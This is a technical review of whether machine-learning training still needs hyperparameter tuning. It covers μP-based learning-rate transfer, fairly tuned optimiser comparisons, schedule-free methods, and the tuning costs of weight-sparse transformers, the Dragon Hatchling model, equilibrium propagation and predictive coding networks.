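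Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, compared transfer with a formula fitted entirely to small runs. To fit the formula, they trained mixture-of-experts models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters on about 120 billion tokens and extrapolated the results to 500 billion:

best learning rate = 38.46 × N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35)

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Multiplying N by ten lowers the rate by 40%, and multiplying D by ten lowers it by 55%. The researchers tested transfer by tuning a 2-billion-parameter model and rescaling its settings with μP and its extensions.

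They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, and the fitted formula gave better results than transfer at both sizes. After a final stage of training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on MMLU with the fitted rate and 42.2% with transfer. On CMMLU, a similar test in Chinese, it scored 42.8% and 40.6%.

This is a realistic test at a useful scale, but it doesn't isolate μP's width rule. The transfer method also used the training-length rule from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who had tested it only with a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually. They warned that the rule might not suit other schedules, and Zhou and colleagues kept the rate constant for most of training. The test was also easier for the fitted formula than it might seem, because the smaller target model was only a third larger than the biggest model used to fit it.

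Zhou and colleagues also found that a change in architecture had removed part of the problem μP was meant to solve, so μP may matter less than it used to. Many recent models standardise the quantities that determine their attention scores. With this step, the scores stayed under control as the models got wider, even without μP. When the researchers left the step out of the calculation, the scores grew with width, as μP's inventors had described.

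The two groups disagree about how much separate settings for different components help. Zhou and colleagues tuned the learning rate of four parts of the network individually and gained almost nothing. Mlodozeniec and colleagues divided the network more finely and tuned more than the learning rate, which may be why they gained more.

### Optimisers after equal tuning

Theory could also help by producing better optimisers, but many reported improvements came from comparisons with badly tuned alternatives. Wen and colleagues showed that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied recipe for GPT-3 could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Several papers had used that recipe as the baseline for optimisers they described as up to twice as fast as AdamW.

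Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten rivals on models with 130 to 520 million parameters, trained on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter. They changed one setting at a time, kept any clear improvement, and repeated this until no change helped. AdamW never needed more than 1.4 times as much data as a rival to reach the same loss. The rivals that needed the least data were matrix-based optimisers such as Muon and SOAP, which transform the update to a whole table of weights instead of scaling each weight separately.

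At 1.2 billion parameters, the advantage had shrunk to about 1.1. On ten language tests, the model trained with Muon averaged 66.98 and the one trained with AdamW averaged 67.15. An extrapolation suggested that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, with 20 tokens per parameter.

Comparing optimisers with the same settings was unfair because their best settings differed. The best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, which uses less memory, and 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing runs before they finished was also misleading, because the ranking could change as the learning rate fell.

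Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that the advantage shrinks because the settings are scaled poorly. They derived μP rules for Muon, SOAP and the related optimiser Shampoo, and made weight decay inversely proportional to model width. All three then trained models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. With ordinary scaling, the advantage quickly disappeared.

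Small errors in the settings matter here because loss falls so slowly with compute. If it falls as compute to the power −0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute. Wen and colleagues used a fitted law to choose the settings for their largest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the law's settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best found by a full search, but they checked this only for AdamW. If the law was less accurate for Muon, it would have made Muon look worse. The evidence therefore supports a real gain of 10 to 40% at around a billion parameters, well below the twofold gains in earlier papers, but doesn't establish the gain in much larger models.

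### Algorithms that set their own learning rate

Some optimisers remove a setting altogether. In an ordinary schedule, the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so developers have to decide in advance how long training will last. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps two versions of the weights. The first moves at a nearly constant rate, and the second is the running average of the first's positions. After 10 steps, a new position counts for about a tenth of the average, and after 1,000 steps for about a thousandth. The averaged weights therefore settle as if the learning rate were falling, and developers can stop at any time.

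AlgoPerf is a competition that measures how quickly training algorithms reach a target. In one track, each entry must use the same settings for every task, apart from the batch size. A schedule-free version of AdamW won this track in the first competition. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), it was about 10% faster than a baseline that could try five groups of settings for each task. The winner of the track that allowed such tuning was about 24% faster still. Both figures cover only the seven tasks that the compared algorithms completed.

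Removing the learning-rate schedule has worked better than automating the learning rate itself. In *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025), schedule-free Adam easily beat Mechanic and Prodigy, two methods that choose the learning rate automatically. Someone still has to choose the learning rate for schedule-free Adam.

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, for 13 entries on nine tasks, including translation, speech recognition and language modelling. An updated schedule-free AdamW came first, but it reached the target on only six of the nine tasks. AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, came second. That entry was supposed to introduce the slower average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks took at most about 113,000, so it was in effect a well-tuned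 AdamW. A version that used the slower average properly came twelfth.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also measured the value of tuning for each task by trying 100 combinations of settings for each of four optimisers. The table shows scores averaged over the nine tasks. A score of 1 means training takes all the time allowed, and 2 means it takes half.

| Optimiser | Settings varied | Best single combination | Best combination for each task | Share kept |
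|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW, a variant of AdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo, which adds a second level of momentum | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% |

Even these shares are optimistic for a new task, because the researchers chose the best single combination after seeing its results on the same nine tasks. The learning rate was always one of the two most important settings. For NAdamW, the best learning rates for two speech-recognition models barely overlapped, although both learned from the same recordings.

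*ScheduleFree+* (Defazio, 2026) describes a newer version of the schedule-free method for language models, with neither a learning rate nor a schedule to set. Defazio also led the original schedule-free work. The new version beat leading schedules by 31% in training runs with 1,000 tokens per parameter. This is the best evidence so far that developers could stop tuning these two settings in language models, but AlgoPerf shows why success on one kind of task may not carry over to others.

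### What developers still search for

Developers now get their settings from a mixture of theory, fitted formulas and search.

| Choice | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|
| Change in learning rate with width | Theory, sometimes with a measured exponent |
| Change in learning rate with depth | Theory, with competing rules |
| Change in learning rate with batch size | Theory |
| Change in learning rate with training length | Mostly formulas fitted to smaller runs |
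| Starting learning rate and weight decay | Search on small models |
| Shape of the schedule | Search, unless averaging replaces it |
| Mixture of training data | Experiment, or copying an earlier model |
| Reinforcement-learning settings | Software defaults and experiment |

Mlodozeniec and colleagues show why the best schedule for a long run is hard to predict from short runs. They compared 4,842 schedules for each of five training lengths, and the best schedule for a shorter run never matched the start of the best one for a longer run.

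None of these rules covers how much code or mathematics to include in the training data. Wen and colleagues based their data mixture on the one used for OLMo 2, an earlier open model. Simon and colleagues list "predictive tools for dataset design" among the goals that learning mechanics has yet to achieve.

Reinforcement learning adds more settings to choose. In GRPO, a common method, a model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from how their rewards differ. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes starting from a software library's default settings because a full search would have cost too much. The researchers then read the model's answers and adjusted the settings until they were good and varied enough to earn different rewards. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) gives one learning rate, 0.000001, for models of up to 32 billion parameters. These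 are only two examples, but neither used a scaling rule like those for ordinary training.

### Whether the theory has been useful

*Quick Paper Review*, an online critique of Simon and colleagues' paper, argues that "learning dynamics as a field has yielded little practical fruit". It accepts μP as the main exception but adds that researchers could have found such rules by experiment or with very simple models. It also reports that engineers who train language models have not found the academic theory useful.

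Simon and colleagues answer that theory already helps developers divide compute between model size and data, transfer settings from small models, design optimisers and trace a model's behaviour to its training data. They expect a more complete theory to give more precise guidance. The compute example is weak, because the scaling laws developers use to divide compute are formulas fitted to data. Transferring settings is a much better example. Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that a wrong scaling rule can erase an optimiser's whole advantage, so a correct rule is valuable even if it could have been derived more simply. But the critique is right that the successes are narrow, and almost all of them concern how to rescale a setting already found.

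To show that tuning is unnecessary, researchers would have to fix every setting by a stated procedure before training, and an independent group would then have to search hard for better settings and fail. The test should cover new architectures, new kinds of data and reinforcement learning, and should count the compute used in any small preliminary runs. A reasonable standard would be a loss within 0.1% of the best found by the search, which is equivalent to about 2% of compute at the exponent of −0.05. Wen and colleagues' fitted law roughly met that standard for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, but only after extensive searches in 12 smaller setups. On AlgoPerf, a single group of settings would have to keep nearly all the performance of task-by-task tuning, but the best of the four optimisers kept about two-thirds.

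## What the alternatives cost, and whether they need less tuning

Additive models can match neural networks on ordinary tables of data, but readable or brain-like designs that compete on language or photographs are much harder to find. Researchers have tried removing most of a language model's connections, building a language model from simulated neurons and synapses, and training image classifiers with local learning rules. Removing connections made parts of a model far easier to read, but it took an enormous amount of computing power. The clearest reduction in tuning came from μP, which ordinary networks already use.

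### Language models with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, so the model is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

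Training starts with an ordinary dense network. After every AdamW step, the program keeps the largest weights in each table and sets the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, it gradually reduces the number of weights it keeps to the target. A weight at zero can return if a later update makes it large enough to keep.

To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with everything outside it held at its average activation. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

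Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, at least by this test.

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
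2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string.
3. A positive signal favours a double closing mark and a negative signal favours a single one.

The two neurons and the attention channels they feed have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. A person could check all of them. By comparison, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to explain most of how Llama chooses a verb, although the tasks and models are very different.

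Another circuit led to a prediction about the model's mistakes. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's signal over the preceding text, and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. Among 20 tokens, the average is only 0.1, so the model closes just one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model fails on long nested lists, as do dense models of similar ability. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible label, because the circuit explained behaviour outside the examples used to find it.

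These cases are not typical. The researchers chose three circuits that seemed simple and spent about a day studying each in detail. The bracket circuit needed some manual simplification, and more complex tasks still involved neurons with several meanings. The circuits also do much worse on a stricter test, which replaces the activations outside the circuit with values from other text instead of averages.

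*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models individually, far more than in dense models. It examines a sparse model of code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m as a second dense control. A weight can still contribute differently to different circuits, so one explanation may not cover everything it does.

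### The price of sparse weights

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If loss is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a 100-fold cut in computing power raises the loss by about 26%, and a 1,000-fold cut raises it by about 41%.

Better software would recover only part of this loss. Modern chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on the circuits built for this, but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits. A sparse model's few nonzero weights are scattered among zeros, so the fast circuits would mostly multiply by zero. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while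 keeping them readable.

For a fixed total number of weights, keeping fewer of them nonzero made circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. This is partial evidence that extra neurons make a network easier to interpret when the number of adjustable weights stays the same, although having fewer connections per neuron could also explain the result.

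The design needed more tuning than an ordinary transformer. The researchers searched for a new learning rate in every experiment. They found that sparser models need higher rates, so they scaled the rate by one over the square root of the number of nonzero weights. Under this rule, a model with a quarter as many nonzero weights gets twice the rate. They also had to choose how quickly to remove weights, how many neurons could be active, and the minimum number of connections per neuron. Their largest, sparsest models did better when the researchers removed weights over 80% of training instead of half.

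Finding the circuits required a separate search with a pruning program. The researchers retuned the program's eight settings for each combination of model and task, using 256 runs each time, or 5,120 runs per model across all 20 tasks. The early runs usually gave poor circuits and the later ones gave much better ones, so a circuit's measured size depends partly on how thoroughly the researchers tuned the search.

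One way to avoid this drawback would be to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with simple maps that translate its activations into those of a dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second test, on the punctuation at the end of a line, had a weaker effect. This use of sparse models is promising, but the researchers describe the results as preliminary.

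### The Dragon Hatchling

*The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues at the company Pathway, 2025) describes a language model inspired by the brain. The model's neurons can't have negative activity, and only about 5% are active at a time. Whittington and Dorrell argue that similar constraints make biological neurons readable.

The model has two kinds of connection. Backpropagation sets the permanent ones during training. The temporary ones, which the researchers call synapses, change as the model reads and serve as its short-term memory. If neuron i is active and neuron j then becomes active, the synapse between them strengthens:

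new strength = old strength + activity of i × activity of j

The strength rises by 0.2 when the activities are 0.5 and 0.4. Neuroscientists call this Hebbian learning. The model also weakens older contributions so that they don't outweigh newer ones.

A model with 32,768 neurons has more than a billion possible synapses in each layer, too many to store. Kosowski and colleagues instead trained a version that keeps a summary of 256 numbers per neuron, and they reconstruct individual synapses when they want to examine them. The permanent weights form three tables of 32,768 × 256 numbers, about 25 million parameters in total, and every layer uses the same three tables.

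The researchers compared the design with transformers like GPT-2 at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. On a translation task, an extended version with extra gates matched the transformer at every size they tested. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, so this doesn't show that the design can compete with current models. The two designs also differ in how much computation they do with the same number of parameters. A transformer normally uses each weight once per token, while an eight-layer Dragon Hatchling uses each one about eight times, before any saving from inactive neurons.

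The evidence on tuning is more encouraging. Kosowski and colleagues made their models larger by adding neurons and keeping all other settings fixed. For the transformers, they had to increase both width and depth and retune dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This suggests that their design is simple to scale, at least on one task. It doesn't show how close the fixed settings were to the best ones, and someone still had to choose them.

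To find readable synapses, the researchers searched for ones whose strength separated sentences about a concept from other sentences. One synapse strengthened at mentions of currencies, including "British Pound" and its French equivalent, "livre sterling". They then tested it on 50 new sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that didn't mention currencies. Across all 2,500 possible pairs of a currency sentence and a politics sentence, the synapse was stronger for the currency sentence about 95% of the time.

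This supports the claim that the synapse tracks currencies, but it gives little evidence of how readable the whole model is. One of the paper's models has 8,192 neurons in each of four groups, which allows 67 million synapses within one group. A search through that many candidates might find one for currencies even if most had no clear meaning. Repeating the search on a copy with random weights and labeling a random sample of synapses would be useful controls. Unlike the quotation-mark circuit, a label also doesn't explain how the model uses the synapse to choose a word.

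Because the neurons are separate, engineers can also join two models by placing their neurons side by side. Kosowski and colleagues did this with a French and a Portuguese translation model that had both started from the same Spanish one. Without further training, the combined model translated French and Portuguese into English almost as well as the separate models did. When translating from English, it mixed French, Portuguese and Spanish.

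The model also learns by passing error signals back to earlier tokens, which brains probably can't do. When the researchers removed this step from training, the model could still produce some English but could no longer match concepts between languages. Its success is therefore evidence for the architecture, but doesn't show that a biologically realistic way of learning would work.

### Equilibrium propagation on ImageNet

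Kerjan and colleagues replaced backpropagation with equilibrium propagation, which learns by slightly nudging a network's output. They used it to train a ten-layer predictive coding network on full-size ImageNet photographs. Earlier work with the method had used versions with about a fiftieth as many pixels. Top-5 error is the share of photographs whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses.

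| Training method | Top-5 error | Error of the best guess | Time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 12.20% | 32.35% | 36 hours |
| Nudges towards and away from the answer | 13.23% | 33.81% | 18 days |
| One nudge in a random direction | 14.02% | 34.73% | 10 days |

The loss of accuracy was small, but the best version took 12 times as long as backpropagation. Faster software could probably reduce the time difference. These runs on ordinary chips can't show how well the method would work on hardware designed for it.

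The method adds several settings to the usual ones.

| Added setting | Choices | Effect in smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|
| How to disturb the output | Nudge it, or fix it partway to the answer | Little difference on easier images, but the best kind of nudging was clearly better on harder ones |
| Difference scheme | Nudge towards the answer, away from it, in a random direction, or both ways | Nudging only towards the answer was worse, and the others were close |
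| Nudging strength, β | 0.05 in the ImageNet runs | Little effect between 0.0002 and 0.1 |
| Rounds of settling | 10 in the ImageNet runs | Little effect from four rounds up, in a five-layer network |

Results were not very sensitive to most of these settings, but the details of the settling process could still make training fail. With a standard update rule and five rounds of settling, training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, eventually diverged and gave an average error of 23%. Using ten rounds or a slightly modified rule reduced the error to about 8%. Updating all the layers at once also worked badly, so the researchers alternated between odd and even layers.

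Kerjan and colleagues first tuned the settings that equilibrium propagation shares with backpropagation, so tuning the settings specific to equilibrium propagation was extra work. The shared settings also affected the error more than the learning method did. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, changing the cost function cut the top-5 error by about 19 percentage points with either method, from 55.9% to 36.6% with equilibrium propagation and from 56.0% to 36.5% with backpropagation. The two methods differed by at most 0.1 points. This is a good result for equilibrium propagation as a substitute for backpropagation, but developers would face the same tuning problem as before.

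The best nudging strength may also vary between networks. E P and Srinivasan (2025, *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*) trained a network with connections in both directions, which has to settle even when it is only classifying an image. Strengths from 0.1 to 0.4 made training more stable. Strengths of 0.8 and above prevented learning, while very small ones made training unstable and more sensitive to other settings. The range that worked for Kerjan and colleagues ended at 0.1, the bottom of this range. The results don't conflict, because the networks are very different, but a developer can't safely copy a nudging strength from one kind of network to another.

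With 13 trainable layers, this network matched backpropagation on CIFAR-10, with 93.9% accuracy against 93.8%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, it reached 71.1% against 75.1%. It also used slightly more memory than the backpropagation version, although proponents of local learning often argue that it could use less.

### Predictive coding with a borrowed scaling rule

The best evidence of reduced tuning is in *μPC* (Innocenti, Achour and Buckley, 2025), which trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers. Earlier networks of this kind were very difficult to train at such depths, partly because their signals grew or shrank too much from layer to layer.

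If each layer adds a random contribution as large as the running total, the squared size of the signal doubles at every layer. After 128 layers, the signal is 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹, times its original size. If we divide each contribution by √128, the squared size grows by only 1/128 per layer, and the final signal is about 1.6 times its original size. This scaling is the √L version of μP's depth rule, where L is the number of layers. Theorists developed the rule for networks trained with backpropagation. μPC applies it, along with the width rules, to the energy that a predictive coding network minimises.

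Innocenti and colleagues used no momentum or weight decay and tuned only two settings, the learning rate for the weights and the step size for the activities as they settle. The best values stayed nearly the same across widths and depths, so they could tune an eight-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and reuse its settings at 128 layers. The deep networks reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST in five passes through the data, and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST in fewer than 15.

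These are easy tasks that don't need 128 layers. Kerjan and colleagues' five-layer network, whose design suits images better, reached 99.7% on MNIST. The experiment shows that very deep predictive coding networks can train reliably, but not that the extra depth is useful.

The scaling rule, not biological plausibility, reduces the amount of tuning needed. Standard predictive coding is just as local, yet it trains badly at these depths. μP also gives backpropagation networks transferable learning rates, without a local rule. If anything, predictive coding needs more tuning, because it has two learning rates and backpropagation has one. Trying every combination of five values for each rate takes 25 runs, compared with five for backpropagation.

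It is less clear why μPC works so well. The energy still curves far more steeply in some directions than in others, which makes settling slow, and this gets worse with depth. Innocenti and colleagues prove that for linear networks much wider than they are deep, the energy after settling equals the ordinary loss, so predictive coding makes the same weight changes as backpropagation. In their tests, the two roughly matched at the start of training when the width was about 32 times the depth. But their deepest networks were only four times as wide as they were deep, and the match also weakened during training. μPC therefore doesn't simply reproduce backpropagation, and the proof doesn't fully explain its success at these depths.

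In a related thesis, Innocenti notes that researchers have suggested predictive coding learns faster than backpropagation, but they haven't observed this consistently. Innocenti concludes that predictive coding needs specially designed hardware and more expressive architectures to compete at scale.

### Local learning and readable weights

A local learning rule doesn't limit how many connections a neuron has or how many unrelated things it responds to, so the rule alone doesn't make the weights readable.

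E P and Srinivasan found that equilibrium propagation, a local learning method, gave smaller weights than backpropagation, especially in deeper layers, where they were close to zero. But a thousand weights of 0.01 can together contribute as much as a single weight of 10, so anyone trying to understand the network would still have to account for them all. The sparse transformers are easier to interpret because almost all of their connections are gone.

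The features that seem to help readability also don't depend on local learning. Gao and colleagues used backpropagation to train models with few connections, and Kosowski and colleagues used it to train a model whose neurons have sparse, non-negative activity. A developer who mainly wants a readable model can therefore adopt these constraints without changing the learning rule.

### A fair comparison

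The existing experiments are hard to compare because they hold different things constant. Gao and colleagues matched the loss, Kosowski and colleagues matched the number of parameters and the training data, and Kerjan and colleagues matched the architecture. To decide whether a design's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, researchers should give each design the same data and the same total computing power, including tuning runs, and let each team try the same fixed number of settings.

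This would be a hard test for sparse transformers. A dense model with the same loss needs at most 1% of the computing power, so its developers could use the rest to train a better model or build tools for interpreting it. For example, Arora and colleagues reduced the size of circuits in an ordinary model about 100-fold just by measuring neurons directly, a larger reduction than the 16-fold difference in circuit size between sparse and dense models.

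For local learning, the experiment should separate the learning rule from the scaling rule by training four versions of the same network.

| Version | Learning rule | Scaling |
|---|---|---|
| A | Backpropagation | Standard |
| B | Backpropagation | μP |
| C | Predictive coding | Standard |
| D | Predictive coding | μP |

The researchers would tune each version on a small network with the same number of trials, then reuse the best settings on a large network and search there for better ones. If μP reduces the need for tuning, B and D should do almost as well with the reused settings as with the best ones found on the large network, while A and C should do much worse with the reused settings. If local learning helps, C should do better than A, or D better than B. The task should be at least as hard as ImageNet, because some differences between methods appeared on ImageNet but not on easier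 images.

A test of readability shouldn't favour any one design. Researchers who didn't build the models could study each one for a fixed time and then predict its mistakes on unusual inputs, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists. They should do the same for a dense model, using the best available interpretability tools, and for copies with random weights. A structured design would be worth its disadvantages if these researchers could predict its mistakes clearly better than those of a dense model that used the same total computing power.
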